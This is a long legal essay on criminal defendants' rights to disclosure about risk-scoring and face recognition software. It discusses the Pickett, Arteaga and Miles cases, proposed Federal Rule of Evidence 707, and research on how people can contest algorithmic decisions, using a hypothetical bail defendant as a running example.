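R. has the least use for the source code, the instructions that programmers wrote. Anyone with the weights can check the code's result in R.'s case by doing the sum by hand. If the hand calculation gives 55 percent and the screen shows 63, the defence has reason to examine the code. DNA software does too many calculations for anyone to repeat by hand, so a programming mistake could stay hidden.

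The defence needs the same kinds of record for a face search, but each is harder to interpret. According to the New Jersey Appellate Division in *State v. Arteaga* (2023), police can edit the photograph they submit (the probe) to change the lighting, the colour or even the person's expression. The defence therefore needs both the original and the edited copy.

The size of the database matters too. Suppose that, at the threshold the police have set, the software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in every 100,000. A search of 50,000 photographs would wrongly match a stranger at most about half the time. A search of 5 million would produce about 50 innocent candidates. If the culprit's photograph isn't in the database, every candidate is innocent, and nobody could tell this from the list.

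### The Brady rule

*Brady v. Maryland* (1963) sets the constitutional minimum for disclosure. Prosecutors violate due process if they withhold evidence that is favourable to the accused and material to guilt or punishment, even if they act in good faith. The rule also covers evidence that would help the defence discredit a witness. Not knowing about the evidence doesn't excuse prosecutors, because they must find out what the police and others working on the case for the government know.

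The requirement that evidence be "material" removes much of this protection. *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure* (Lesley, 2026) describes how Florida police used face recognition to identify Willie Lynch as a suspected drug dealer. They didn't tell him they had used it, or that the system had given the match only one star for confidence. A Florida court rejected his *Brady* claim because he hadn't shown a reasonable probability that disclosure would have changed the outcome of his trial. That is very hard for a defendant to show without having had the chance to investigate the system's other possible matches.

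*Brady* may also be of little use to R. at a bail hearing, because the hearing decides neither guilt nor punishment. The score usually comes from a court agency or a supplier, which may not count as part of the prosecution. New Jersey judges once ruled that prosecutors had no *Brady* duty to produce a private company's repair data on a breath-testing machine. The defendant had to demand it from the company.

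A legislature can fix this directly. Lesley describes an Idaho law that gives defendants access to all the documents, data and records on a pretrial risk tool, and bars anyone from using trade secrecy to block a request. In Idaho, R.'s lawyer could get the five weights by asking for them.

### State v. Pickett

Without such a law, a judge has to weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the defence's need for disclosure. New Jersey's Appellate Division set out a way to do this in *State v. Pickett* (2021). Prosecutors wanted an expert to testify that DNA software connected Pickett to a murder. His lawyers asked for the source code and related records, including test results, bug reports and change logs, so they could challenge the software at a hearing on its scientific reliability. The trial judge refused, but the Appellate Division reversed that decision.

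The test has two steps. Whoever wants to keep the material secret must first show good cause. If they do, the defendant must show a "particularized need" for it, and the judge considers:

- whether there is a rational basis for ordering disclosure, including how far expert testimony supports the request;
- how specific the request is;
- whether the court can protect the company's property in some other way, such as a protective order;
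- anything else particular to the case.

R. would probably pass this test. R. disputes the missed court date, needs the weights to show that it changes the label, and is asking for five numbers. The court could order R.'s lawyer not to publish them. A request for "everything about the tool" would be much weaker.

Pickett's lawyers got the source code under a protective order. The court thought independent review of source code was critical to judging reliability in suitable cases, especially where civil liberties are at stake. But prosecutors in that case planned to put the software's results before a jury, whereas the results of a face search may never be put before one.

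### State v. Arteaga

In November 2019 a man robbed a shop in West New York, New Jersey, hit an employee with a pistol and took $8,950. Detectives sent a still from the security footage to a state intelligence centre, which found no match and offered to try again with a better image. The detectives instead sent the raw footage to the New York police. A detective there chose a different still, ran a search with it and named Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". Two shop workers then each picked his photograph from a separate set of six.

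Arteaga's lawyers asked for thirteen items about the search. Prosecutors supplied two, the matched photograph and the list of candidates with their scores. Many of the results contained two independent sets of matches for the same image, so the New York police had apparently used more than one database or more than one program, but the defence couldn't tell which.

The trial judge refused to order disclosure of the other eleven. The judge reasoned that New York controlled the search, that the search had produced "nothing more than a photograph" resembling the man in the footage, and that the witnesses had supplied the grounds for the arrest.

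The New Jersey Appellate Division reversed this in June 2023. The New York police had run the search at New Jersey's request, so they were part of the prosecution team. Prosecutors argued that Arteaga should demand the items himself, but didn't claim that they were unable to get them. The court put the burden of obtaining them on the state because the technology was new and untested. It applied the *Pickett* factors and ordered disclosure of all thirteen items, including the source code. A detailed declaration by a defence expert helped, as did the absence of any trade secret claim.

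The court found the identification procedure flawed, but not so badly that a jury couldn't hear the evidence, so it did not throw out the two identifications. Arteaga won only the right to information. The title of Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops' use* (2024) is apt, because prosecutors then said they couldn't supply the items, and Arteaga spent nearly four years in pretrial detention.

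### State v. Miles

The New Jersey Supreme Court took up the issue in *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026). In June 2021 somebody shot and killed Ahmad McPherson on a street in Jersey City. A confidential informant, who hadn't seen the shooting, watched footage recorded two blocks away and recognised a man he knew as "Fat Daddy". He also gave the police the man's Instagram username. An officer ran the profile picture through face recognition software and reported "a positive match" for Tybear Miles. Later, at a time the report doesn't specify, the informant saw a police photograph of Miles and said that he was Fat Daddy.

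The lists from the software were less clear than "a positive match". One search ranked Miles eighth of ten, while the other put five different photographs of him in the top five places. The second result is fairly good evidence that the profile picture shows Miles, but it makes the first harder to understand. The searches may have used different programs, different databases or different edits of the picture, and four pages of results don't show which.

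The trial judge had ordered the same thirteen items as in *Arteaga*. On 24 June 2026 the supreme court unanimously rejected "a rigid thirteen-item checklist" and held that what a defendant can get depends on the case. It required the state to disclose which tools it had used and how, and expected a fair trial to require at least this basic information in most cases. It reversed the order to disclose source code and other proprietary material, but Miles can ask again if he shows a particularized need.

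The items are easier to follow when grouped by the question each one answers:

| Question | Items in the *Arteaga* list | Position after *Miles* |
|---|---|---|
| Which software was it? | 1: name, maker, version and year | Disclose |
| How often is it wrong? | 4: error rates and how someone measured them; 5: results in federal tests | Disclose the main performance figures, including public documents on error rates |
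| What did police put in? | 6: original photograph; 7: edited copies and a list of edits | Disclose |
| Where did the software look? | 11: size, sources, upkeep and privacy policy of the database, and who has access | Disclose information about the database |
| What came out? | 8: matched photograph, with its score or rank; 9: what the scores mean; 10: list of candidates | Disclose; Miles already had part of 8 and 10 |
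| What did the operator do? | 12: report and notes; 13: name and training | Disclose |
| How does the software compare faces? | 2: source code; 3: the features it measures and their weights | Code only after a showing of need; probably the same for item 3 if it is proprietary |

The state must still disclose most of the items on the list. This seems the right place to draw the first line, because those items include nearly all the ones a defence lawyer can use without an expert. Error rates are the weak part of the disclosure. Published tests may use much clearer photographs than the police had, and a low error rate on passport pictures is weak evidence of accuracy on a blurred still.

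Courts in other states may not follow *Miles*, because New Jersey has an unusually generous "open file" approach that lets defendants get anything relevant, and the court relied on that as well as on *Brady*. Lesley, whose employer, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, filed a brief in the case, wants other courts to adopt *Miles* and go further on proprietary material. A Florida judge who follows the *Lynch* ruling could accept the New Jersey court's reasoning about relevance and still deny the request.

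### "Only an investigative lead"

Prosecutors in *Miles* argued that the search was only an investigative tool, which they wouldn't mention at trial, and that the informant alone would have led them to Miles. Their position has some merit, since police often follow up anonymous tips, and nobody has to prove that a tip was reliable if the evidence it led to is sound.

But a face search can affect the evidence it leads to. A tip might point to anyone, whereas the software searches a huge database for the person who looks most like the culprit. Police then show that person's photograph to a witness and ask whether he looks like the culprit. As the Appellate Division pointed out in *Arteaga*, if the match is wrong, the real robber isn't among the photographs.

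Suppose two witnesses with poor memories each pick from six photographs. If they guess, each has a one in six chance of choosing the innocent suspect, and both will choose him about 3 percent of the time. If his strong resemblance to the robber raises each witness's chance to 60 percent, both will choose him 36 percent of the time. Their matching identifications then mostly reflect the resemblance the software had already found, so they aren't independent confirmation of it. A jury that doesn't know about the search can't take this into account.

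The argument is much weaker for some of the evidence in *Miles*. Miles's sister and former girlfriend identified him in stills from other cameras, and neither is likely to confuse him with a stranger who looks like him. The court still listed discrediting the identifications among its reasons for disclosure. Its other reasons are stronger. None of the people interviewed had identified Miles as the shooter, no camera had recorded the shooting, and the software had listed other people who might be worth investigating. Miles also disputes that the police would have reached his relatives without the search. The defence can't test the claim that a lead made no difference without knowing what the lead was and when police got it.

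Even the state's attorney general, who opposed wider disclosure, agreed that it was prudent to reveal which image police had submitted and which matches the software returned. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether to disclose how the software works.

A duty to identify the tools would do little for a defendant who doesn't know that police ran a search. Lesley reports that officers sometimes write only that they identified a suspect through "investigative means", and that courts have rejected as "too speculative" requests to find out whether police used face recognition. Police should therefore have to record every search in the case file.

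### Secrecy, cost and the source code

Lesley reports that between 2013 and 2018, courts in at least five states accepted trade secrecy as a reason to deny access to information about algorithms. In 2019, New York prosecutors gave the same reason for withholding details of a face search for a man accused of stealing socks. The software's maker has a real interest in keeping its work from competitors, but a defence lawyer isn't one, and a protective order can forbid everyone who sees the code from copying it or using it outside the case.

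The burden of producing and reviewing source code is a better argument for limiting disclosure. An expert needs a long time to read the code, and the state has to obtain it from a company that may be reluctant. New Jersey's police chiefs argued in *Miles* that disclosure of code should be rare. The court's order to disclose the basics first makes sense because most of the basics are easy to produce and may show that nobody needs the rest.

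The second step of *Pickett* is circular, however, because defendants have to show a need for material they have never seen. Miles's lawyer told the court, "I don't know how helpful it will be in my case," and the court treated this honest statement as a reason to wait. But a lawyer who hasn't seen the code can hardly know whether it contains a mistake.

Disclosing the basics first partly solves this circular problem. If R.'s lawyer learned the version number and found that the supplier had fixed a fault in the next version, that would be a specific reason to ask for more. The two searches that ranked Miles so differently could also be a reason. But someone has to turn such a clue into a declaration, and in *Arteaga* that took an expert. The public defender gave the supreme court the *Arteaga* expert's report, but the court still wanted evidence about the particular software used on Miles.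 Defendants who can't pay for an expert will often get only the basics.

A judge could let one independent expert examine the code under a protective order before deciding whether the defence needs full access. That would reduce the expense and the risk of a leak. The order should allow the expert to report any mistake that affects other people. If an expert working for R. found a fault in the county's tool and had to keep quiet about it, everyone else the tool had scored would have to find it again themselves.

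Reading a neural network's code explains little, so a defence expert may learn more about a face recognition system by running it. The expert could submit the unedited photograph and see whether the defendant still appears in the results, or search with similar stills of people whose identity is known. *Miles* doesn't expressly address this kind of access. A judge who finds a request for source code too broad should ask whether a day's access to the software would be enough.

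### Keeping records so that someone can rerun the result

A right to disclosure does little to help the defence if nobody kept the records. In *Miles*, the state police searched their system and had "no record of a request related to this case". The public defender thought it very unclear where the results had come from. In the New Jersey breath-test case, the state couldn't supply the data because staff routinely erased it when they recalibrated the machine. The court found no violation that justified reversing the conviction.

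Language models make disclosure more urgent because their answers to the same question vary. A memo for the federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules describes a 2024 New York dispute over a trust. An expert had used Microsoft Copilot to check a calculation of damages, but couldn't remember what he had typed or say what sources Copilot had used. The court tried Copilot itself, got a different figure each time it entered the same question, and found the expert's calculation unreliable.

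For R.'s tool, the court should save the version number, the entries and their sources, the percentage, the threshold, any manual change and the name of the clerk. Anyone could then recalculate the score years later and should get 63 percent. With a language model, the court must also save the full instructions, the documents the model processed, the settings and the complete answer, because a rerun may not reproduce the answer even with the same inputs and settings.

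Rerunning a face search is harder because police keep adding and deleting photographs. A search repeated five years later could return different people even if the software hadn't changed. Copying the whole database for every search would be expensive, and it would preserve photographs that the police should have deleted for privacy reasons. A sensible compromise is to keep the probe photograph, the settings, the full list of candidates with their scores, and a log of what the database contained on the day of the search.

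Courts also have to decide what to do when the records are missing. Without a remedy, an agency would be better off keeping poor records than good ones. The New Jersey Public Defender's *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Public Defender* (2025) treats the right to the material as separate from the remedy for failing to disclose it, and the supreme court left the remedy in *Miles* to the trial judge. A judge might tell the jury about the missing records, limit what the police can say about the investigation, or exclude evidence that came from the search.

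### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

When prosecutors do want a jury to see an AI output, the judge has to decide whether to admit it. Rule 702 of the federal rules already requires expert testimony to help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable methods, and apply those methods reliably to the case. An expert who relies on AI has to show that the AI is reliable too. The same memo describes a federal court in Delaware that rejected an expert's figures partly because he couldn't explain how a commercial tool had scored the importance of patents.

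The rules of evidence leave a gap when no expert testifies, because a police officer who merely ran the software might report its output to the jury. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces a summary of work by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who notes that no rule directly stops an officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

The committee published a proposed Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. Under the text in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026), if a human witness giving the same opinion would have to meet the four requirements of Rule 702, "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert would be admissible only if it met them too. The rule would exempt "simple scientific instruments".

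More than 70 written comments followed. Many commenters thought "machine-generated" was far too broad, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that, taken literally, it covers a computer printout. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant because the existing rules on experts already deal with sophisticated computer analysis, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Some commenters thought there was no problem to solve yet, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said the problem was already occurring, especially in criminal cases.

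Another worry was that the rule would encourage lawyers to offer AI evidence without an expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. That is a good answer to the complaint that the rule would allow something new, though not to those who want an expert in every case.

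The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) revised the draft in response. The new version covers products of "artificial intelligence", requires advance notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. On 7 May the committee decided not to publish this version for comment yet, and in its report for the parent committee's June meeting it said the draft needed further study with technical experts. Any version is more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

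The committee scheduled that discussion for 15 October 2026. One subject was whether the rule is necessary, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Public reports don't make clear what the committee decided. An undated Law360 article, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

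Bellin would instead extend the hearsay rule to AI output, so witnesses generally couldn't repeat it in court, just as they generally can't repeat what another person told them. He would allow exceptions for evidence that deserves to be heard. The committee thinks hearsay is a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine software. Bellin's proposal would at least stop an officer from casually repeating a chatbot's conclusion, but the defence would still need discovery to learn how the chatbot produced it.

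### Why a reliability rule is not an explanation

A judge applying Rule 702 or the draft Rule 707 asks whether a method works well enough for a jury to hear the result. An explanation can help show that, but so can testing. The committee's draft note says that if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, a judge should usually find it unreliable. But the note allows the side offering the evidence to overcome this with an expert's account of how developers trained the system and studies showing a low error rate. A defendant could therefore lose the argument about reliability without learning why the software picked them.

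There are good reasons to let testing count. The committee's memo quotes the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who ask whether you would rather trust an untested aircraft with a detailed explanation of why it is safe, or one that has flown safely 100 times but comes with no guaranteed explanation. Most people would choose the second. But a good record doesn't rule out a mistake about one defendant, such as the wrong court date in R.'s file.

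Under the draft note, judges should consider whether the other side has received enough information about how and why the process works, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. These are the parts of the note most useful to a defendant, but a judge only has to consider them and could admit an output that satisfies only some.

A trial rule also comes too late for many people. The federal rules of evidence mostly don't apply when a judge issues an arrest warrant, decides on bail or passes sentence. Prosecutors in *Miles* didn't plan to offer the face search at trial, so Rule 707 would have had nothing to exclude. A jury would never see R.'s score either. A duty to disclose would help both of them more than a stricter rule about what a jury may hear.

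## Contesting the decision: what evidence should overturn it

Suppose R.'s lawyer obtains the whole file, including the entries, the weights, the version number and the tool's error rates. The lawyer still has to give the judge a reason to drop the "high risk" label, and many true facts about the tool are not reason enough. For example, a tool that is wrong about a third of defendants may well be right about R.

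Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, try to state exactly which facts should be enough to overturn a decision. They mostly consider loans and exam cheating. They use "contest" narrowly, to mean getting a decision reversed, whereas *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (2025) includes any means of disputing, reviewing or revising an automated result.

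### Definitions of a wrong decision

The definitions start from a fact, y, that the decision-maker wants to know but can't observe. For R., y is 1 if police would rearrest R. within a year of release, and 0 if they wouldn't. A decision of 1 gives R. the "high risk" label. The judge decides about jail, so in R.'s case the formulas cover only the label.

The normatively correct decision matches the hidden fact:

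d* = y

The epistemically correct decision is the one that R.'s true entries, x, support:

d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, otherwise 0

Here p(x) is the real rate of rearrest among people with those entries, and τ is the threshold, which is 50 percent in R.'s county. The actual decision uses the model's estimate, p̂, and the entries on file, x̃, and either may be wrong:

d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, otherwise 0

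R.'s label is normatively contestable if d̂(x̃) ≠ d*, and epistemically contestable if d̂(x̃) ≠ d(x).

Suppose the tool is perfectly calibrated and the clerks make no mistakes. All 100 people with R.'s entries get the label, and police would rearrest 63 of them. All 100 labels are then epistemically correct, but the labels on the 37 people who would not be rearrested are normatively wrong. Those 37 have the framework's strongest ground for reversal, but they cannot find out that they have it.

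A decision is "contestable" here if it is wrong, whether or not anyone can show it. Most writers use the word to mean that a person is able to challenge the decision. "Normatively" here refers to the decision-maker's own aims, which may be bad.

Freiesleben and colleagues add two weaker levels, which concern people whose entries are close to R.'s:

| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can support it |
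|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | Police would not in fact rearrest R. | Overlooked evidence about R. |
| Epistemic contestability | R.'s true entries don't support the label | A wrong entry, or equally good models that disagree |
| Somewhere contestability | R. or someone similar has the wrong label | Counterfactuals or anchors that clash with common sense |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The estimate for R. or someone similar is off | LIME results that clash with common sense |

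They prove that each of the lower three levels implies the one beneath it, but only if the entries on file are correct. If R.'s file contains someone else's missed court date, R.'s label can be wrong even if the model makes no mistakes about anyone. The top level implies none of the others, as the 37 people show.

### Does a strange explanation prove that R.'s label is wrong?

Many researchers have hoped that people could contest a decision by comparing its explanation with common sense. In one test on German credit records, a model rejected someone who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have accepted the same person asking for 1,382. LIME, which approximates a model's behaviour for cases similar to one person's, also showed that a larger loan improved this applicant's chances. Hardly anyone believes that borrowing more makes a person a safer borrower, so the model had probably made a mistake.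 But the mistake might be either the rejection at 1,344 or the acceptance at 1,382, and the applicant's challenge should succeed only if it was the rejection.

Freiesleben and colleagues make the same point with an artificial model. Each person has a single feature, x, between 0 and 1, which is also their true chance of having whatever property the decision-maker is looking for. The threshold is 0.5. The model's estimate is 2x for people below 0.5 and 2 − 2x for everyone else. The table uses numbers close to theirs:

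| x and true chance | Model's estimate | Right decision | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | No | No |
| 0.26 | 0.52 | No | Yes |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.64 | 0.72 | Yes | Yes |

The person at x = 0.20 learns that someone very similar, at 0.26, got a yes. They can fairly complain that they should get the same decision, but the model's mistake was its decision about the other person. At 0.60, LIME would correctly report that the model's estimate falls as x rises. The model has the direction wrong there, but it still makes the right decision for everyone nearby.

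R.'s lawyer might point to a defendant who has the same entries as R. except for the missed hearing, scores 49 percent, and has no label. The lawyer might then argue that one missed hearing can't make someone dangerous. A judge could accept that argument and conclude that the other defendant should have the label too.

This part of their argument is sound, but it could be stronger. Any threshold separates some people who are almost identical, such as defendants scored at 49.9 and 50.1 percent, and even a perfect model would separate them. A different result for a nearly identical defendant is therefore not evidence of error until someone shows that both defendants belong on the same side of the threshold.

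Freiesleben and colleagues' argument about anchors has a gap. An anchor is a set of conditions that, while they hold, almost always keep the model's decision the same. R.'s anchor is being under 23 with three arrests and a missed date, because the label then stays whether or not R. has a job. R. has no convictions. If nobody without a conviction belonged above the threshold, R.'s own label would be wrong, not just the label of a nearby case. Their counterexample avoids this only because the reason in it applies to values below 0.5, and the person is at 0.55. In practice this helps R. only a little, since the reason alone would show that the label is wrong and the anchor adds nothing. Someone would have to show that people without convictions stay under 50 percent, or that the law forbids labelling them.

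Explanations are also more useful when R. has a document to support the challenge. The explanation "Without the missed date you would score 49 percent" settles the matter if a court record shows that the date belongs to someone else, but it proves little if R. only feels that one hearing shouldn't matter.

### A wrong entry

That court record is the simplest of the three kinds of evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues consider sufficient. The label is wrong if the model is right about people in general, R. can prove what the correct entries are, and the model gives a different decision for them. In symbols, d̂(x) ≠ d̂(x̃) while d̂ = d. R.'s corrected estimate is 49 percent, so the label should be removed.

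The proof assumes that the model is correct, which R. may not believe. This is less of a problem than it looks, because a county that rejects the corrected 49 percent as unreliable can hardly keep relying on the 63 percent. The county also cannot object that 49 is very close to 50, because it chose the threshold itself.

The proof covers only mistakes that change the decision. Removing one wrong arrest would leave R. at 55 percent, and R. would keep the label, so under these definitions R. would have nothing to contest. But a judge weighing R.'s risk against the aunt's offer of a room should still want to know that the figure was 8 points too high.

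The correction has to come from outside the tool. *Designing for Contestation* (2021), which draws lessons from administrative law, includes the question of whether an algorithmic review would just repeat the decision. In R.'s case it would, because the same entries give 63 percent every time, so somebody has to look up who was due in court that day.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Suppose every entry is correct, and a defence expert builds a second model from the county's old cases. The two models are equally accurate on cases that were not used to build either one.

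| Item | County's model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −2.0 | −1.9 |
| Under 23 | +0.9 | +0.5 |
| Three prior arrests | 3 × 0.35 = +1.05 | 3 × 0.30 = +0.90 |
| Missed court date | +0.6 | +0.35 |
| Log-odds | 0.55 | −0.15 |
| Estimate | 63% | 46% |
| "High risk" label | Yes | No |

This is predictive multiplicity, and it can result from trivial choices, such as the random number that determines which old cases the developers train on. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that if the county has no good reason to prefer its own model, it has no good reason to prefer that model's answer about R.

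They also put a number on the problem. Suppose the county repeats its whole procedure 100 times, varying those choices at random and keeping only models that perform well enough, and 60 of the models label R. while 40 don't. There is only one epistemically correct answer, so either the 60 are wrong or the 40 are. The chance that a model produced this way is wrong about R. is therefore at least 40 percent. In general,

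chance of error ≥ the smaller of (share of models that label R., share that don't)

The estimate needs a fairly large set of models. With only two models and a true split of 60 to 40, it would average 24 percent, which is too low.

The expert's second model doesn't show what share of equally good models would leave R. without the label, because the expert may have searched for one that did. If only 1 in 100 does, someone who tries a thousand will find about ten and can show the judge the most favourable. Freiesleben and colleagues want the set of models drawn at random, without regard to the person's entries. For a model with five weights this takes an afternoon, so the county could reasonably do it for everyone it scores. A supplier would have to spend much more to retrain a large neural network 100 times.

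Even a properly drawn set of models doesn't show that R.'s label is wrong. The 40 percent describes the county's procedure, and if "high risk" is the right answer, the 40 dissenting models are wrong. The county could also average the two models in the table, which gives log-odds of 0.20 and an estimate of 55 percent, still above the threshold. The split does show that the label depends partly on luck. Whether that should overturn the label depends on who loses when the evidence is unclear, which can't be settled mathematically.

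It also matters why the models disagree. If nearly all of them put R. between 47 and 53 percent, R. is a borderline case. If they range from 30 to 80 percent, the old cases contain very little information about people like R., and a judge should give any single figure much less weight.

### Evidence the model has no entry for

Now suppose the missed date really is R.'s, but R. was in hospital that day. The entry is correct, so there is nothing to fix in the file. The tool simply has no place for the reason. Freiesleben and colleagues call a fact like this overruling evidence, E, if including it would move the person across the threshold:

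P(y = 1 | x) > τ, but P(y = 1 | x, E) ≤ τ

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle of total evidence requires people to base their beliefs on everything they know. For example, a professor who suspects a student of cheating would look at the student's early drafts, even if the detection software can't.

Nobody knows P(y = 1 | x, E) for R., since the county has no figures on defendants who missed court because they were ill. But we can use the weights to work out how strong the excuse has to be. R.'s score is 0.55 above the threshold and the missed date added 0.6, so the hospital stay has to cancel about 92 percent of that weight to change the label. A judge who thinks it cancels half would put R.'s probability at 56 percent, and the label would stay the same.

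The cause of the hospital stay might also matter. Appendicitis makes the missed date look meaningless, whereas an injury from a fight could raise the estimate. The hospital letter helps R. more on the other question at a bail hearing, whether R. will come back to court.

To support the principle, Freiesleben and colleagues prove that perfect models make no more mistakes on average when they use more evidence. The proof counts every mistake equally, so it holds in general only for a threshold of 50 percent. Suppose a county considers needless detention twice as bad as a rearrest and sets the threshold at 67 percent. A hundred defendants at 70 percent all get the label, and 30 of the labels are mistakes. New evidence then divides them into 50 people at 80 percent and 50 at 60 percent. The second group loses the label, and the mistakes rise to 40, with 10 needless labels in the first group and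 30 missed rearrests in the second. But the harm falls from 60 units to 50 if a needless label counts as two units and a missed rearrest as one. The principle therefore still holds, but it is better stated in terms of harm than the number of mistakes.

It also works for both sides. If R. may bring in a hospital letter, the prosecutor may bring in the video of the knife.

### Justification, recourse and contestability

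Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, are a little more optimistic about explanations, mainly because they expect less of them. They distinguish three purposes. Justification, in their sense, concerns whether an institution should use a model at all, and is mostly a task for experts. Recourse helps someone get a better decision next time. Contestability means giving people information they can use to demand that someone revoke a decision already made.

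They also distinguish evidence good enough to start a review from evidence good enough to overturn a decision, and they require only the first. This distinction matters in cases like the strange loan result, which would lead any sensible bank to look again even though it doesn't prove that the bank wrongly rejected the applicant.

The same counterfactual rarely serves both recourse and contestability. "At 23 you would have scored 41 percent" is useless as recourse because R. can't choose to be 23, but R.'s lawyer needs it to argue that the court shouldn't count age. Knowing that a job would lead to a better score would help R. next time, but it gives the lawyer no grounds to contest this decision.

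Huang and Grote consider whether a counterfactual would expose each of the ways a decision can be wrong. Their argument is strongest for discrimination. If a model would have accepted an applicant had he been white, he has grounds for complaint, even if some smaller change to his application would also have got him accepted. This doesn't contradict Freiesleben and colleagues, who leave ethical objections aside. A counterfactual can't usually show that a prediction is wrong, but it can show that the model used information the rules forbid, in which case the prediction's accuracy doesn't matter.

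Finding the right counterfactual can take many attempts, because a model's bias might appear only when characteristics are combined. For example, a model might favour white men even if it favours neither white applicants nor men overall. Three forbidden characteristics give seven combinations to check, and ten give 1,023.

Counterfactuals can also help when a generally good model doesn't fit one person. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan whom a hospital's model rates as likely to suffer chronic fatigue. He learns from the counterfactual that his diet made the difference, presumably because vegans often get too little iron. But he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much. He can now explain why the pattern doesn't apply to him, though only because he knows a lot about iron. R. can likewise point to the hospital letter, but might never think to mention it without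 learning that the missed date counted.

Counterfactual explanations, which name a change that would alter the decision, are least useful for finding wrong entries in a person's record. Three different changes would remove R.'s label, and if an official mentions only R.'s age, R. won't learn that the file lists a missed date. It is much easier to show people their records and ask whether the entries are correct.

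### A limited number of queries

Since no official can guess which counterfactual someone needs, Huang and Grote would let people query the model themselves, up to a limit. A case worker who knows the model and the law would help them choose their queries. Freiesleben and colleagues propose something similar, called what-if access. In a criminal court, the defence lawyer could do the case worker's job, perhaps with an expert available to help.

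The limit exists because enough queries can reveal the model, or private information about the people whose records the developers used. It makes little sense for a tool like R.'s, because half a dozen queries would reveal all five weights. Any limit low enough to protect the formula is too low to help the defence much, so the court should publish the weights. With a neural network, the limit is a real compromise. Huang and Grote suggest either testing the most likely problems first or spreading the queries across different kinds of factor. Testing the most likely problems first seems better for someone in jail, because a lawyer who has found one good ground can go straight back to the judge.

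In court, the lawyer's queries would also reveal what the defence is worried about, so prosecutors shouldn't see them.

### Contesting by appeal to rules

All of this evidence concerns whether the prediction is right. The French researchers Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer instead let people contest a decision by appealing to norms, meaning the laws, policies and standards it is supposed to follow. They think that for an algorithmic decision to be legitimate, institutions must be able to justify it as well as explain it, and people must be able to contest it. Henin worked on one application, the system that allocates donor hearts in France.

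Their model, Algocate, is an interactive tool that produces evidence for and against a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues consider the idea sound but hard to put into practice, because someone must first write out all the norms in formal logic and rank the strength of the arguments. In R.'s case, one norm might be that courts may count missed hearings, and another that nobody should be penalized for being ill. The software would need both norms and a rule that the second overrides the first. Bail law has many such norms, and lawyers disagree about how to rank them.

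*Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) describes a more flexible version in which the two sides take turns. The institution first asserts its decision, and the person can force it to give a reason simply by denying the claim. The person can also deny the claims behind each reason, until the two sides reach facts such as a date on an identity card. Whoever runs out of strong enough arguments loses.

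The formulas above don't cover several of the arguments that Dignum and colleagues list. R. could argue that the court applied the norm incorrectly, because the legal test is danger to other people and the tool predicts arrests of any kind. R. could also argue that the court misclassified something, for example by treating an arrest without a conviction as proof of an offence. These are ordinary legal arguments, and a bail lawyer can make them without software. But the lawyer needs to know which norm the court applied. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) points out that nobody can contest a rule, an input or an authority that was never recorded.

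### What these accounts leave out in criminal cases

Freiesleben and colleagues hold decision-makers to their own principles and assume that both sides ultimately want the same thing. This assumption is roughly true for a bank, which wants to lend to people who will repay. But a court doesn't choose its own aims. If the law requires a judge to assess the danger a person poses before trial, y should stand for that danger. A label can be epistemically correct for the outcome the tool predicts even if that isn't the outcome the judge must assess. People can challenge the threshold in the same way. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that such choices can be disputed, but they deliberately leave the subject to others.

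Neither paper deals properly with the burden of proof. Huang and Grote leave it to the person affected to detect the error, which may be acceptable for a loan, but the state normally has to prove its case when it wants to jail someone. Suppose the judge thinks there is an even chance that the missed date is R.'s. The estimate stays at 63 percent if R. must prove that it isn't, and falls to 49 percent if the state must prove that it is. A judge who averages the two gets 56 percent, and R. keeps the label because of a fact that nobody has established. The fairest rule is that R. only has to raise a real doubt, and the state, which holds the records, must then resolve it. Courts haven't always applied this rule. Loomis had to show by clear and convincing evidence that his judge had relied on gender.

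The same rule would determine how to treat disagreement among models. A 60 to 40 split among equally good models is weak evidence if the state has to show that R. is high risk, but it doesn't help R. if the burden is on R. to show the opposite.

A better rule can't fix the third omission. Freiesleben and colleagues admit that y is usually unknown when someone makes the decision. A student can sometimes prove what happened in an exam, but R. can't prove y, because it is about what R. would do if released, and if the judge detains R., nobody will ever observe it. R. therefore can't reach the top level in the table.

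Detention also makes the second level harder to reach. Suppose judges release only 20 of every 100 people with R.'s entries, and police rearrest 8 of the 20. The rate for all 100 could be anything from 8 percent, if none of the other 80 would have been rearrested, to 88 percent, if all of them would. Judges probably release the people who seem safest, so developers can't assume that the other 80 would have been rearrested at the same rate. When judges follow a "high risk" label more often, they release fewer of the people who have it, which leaves less evidence of whether the label is correct.

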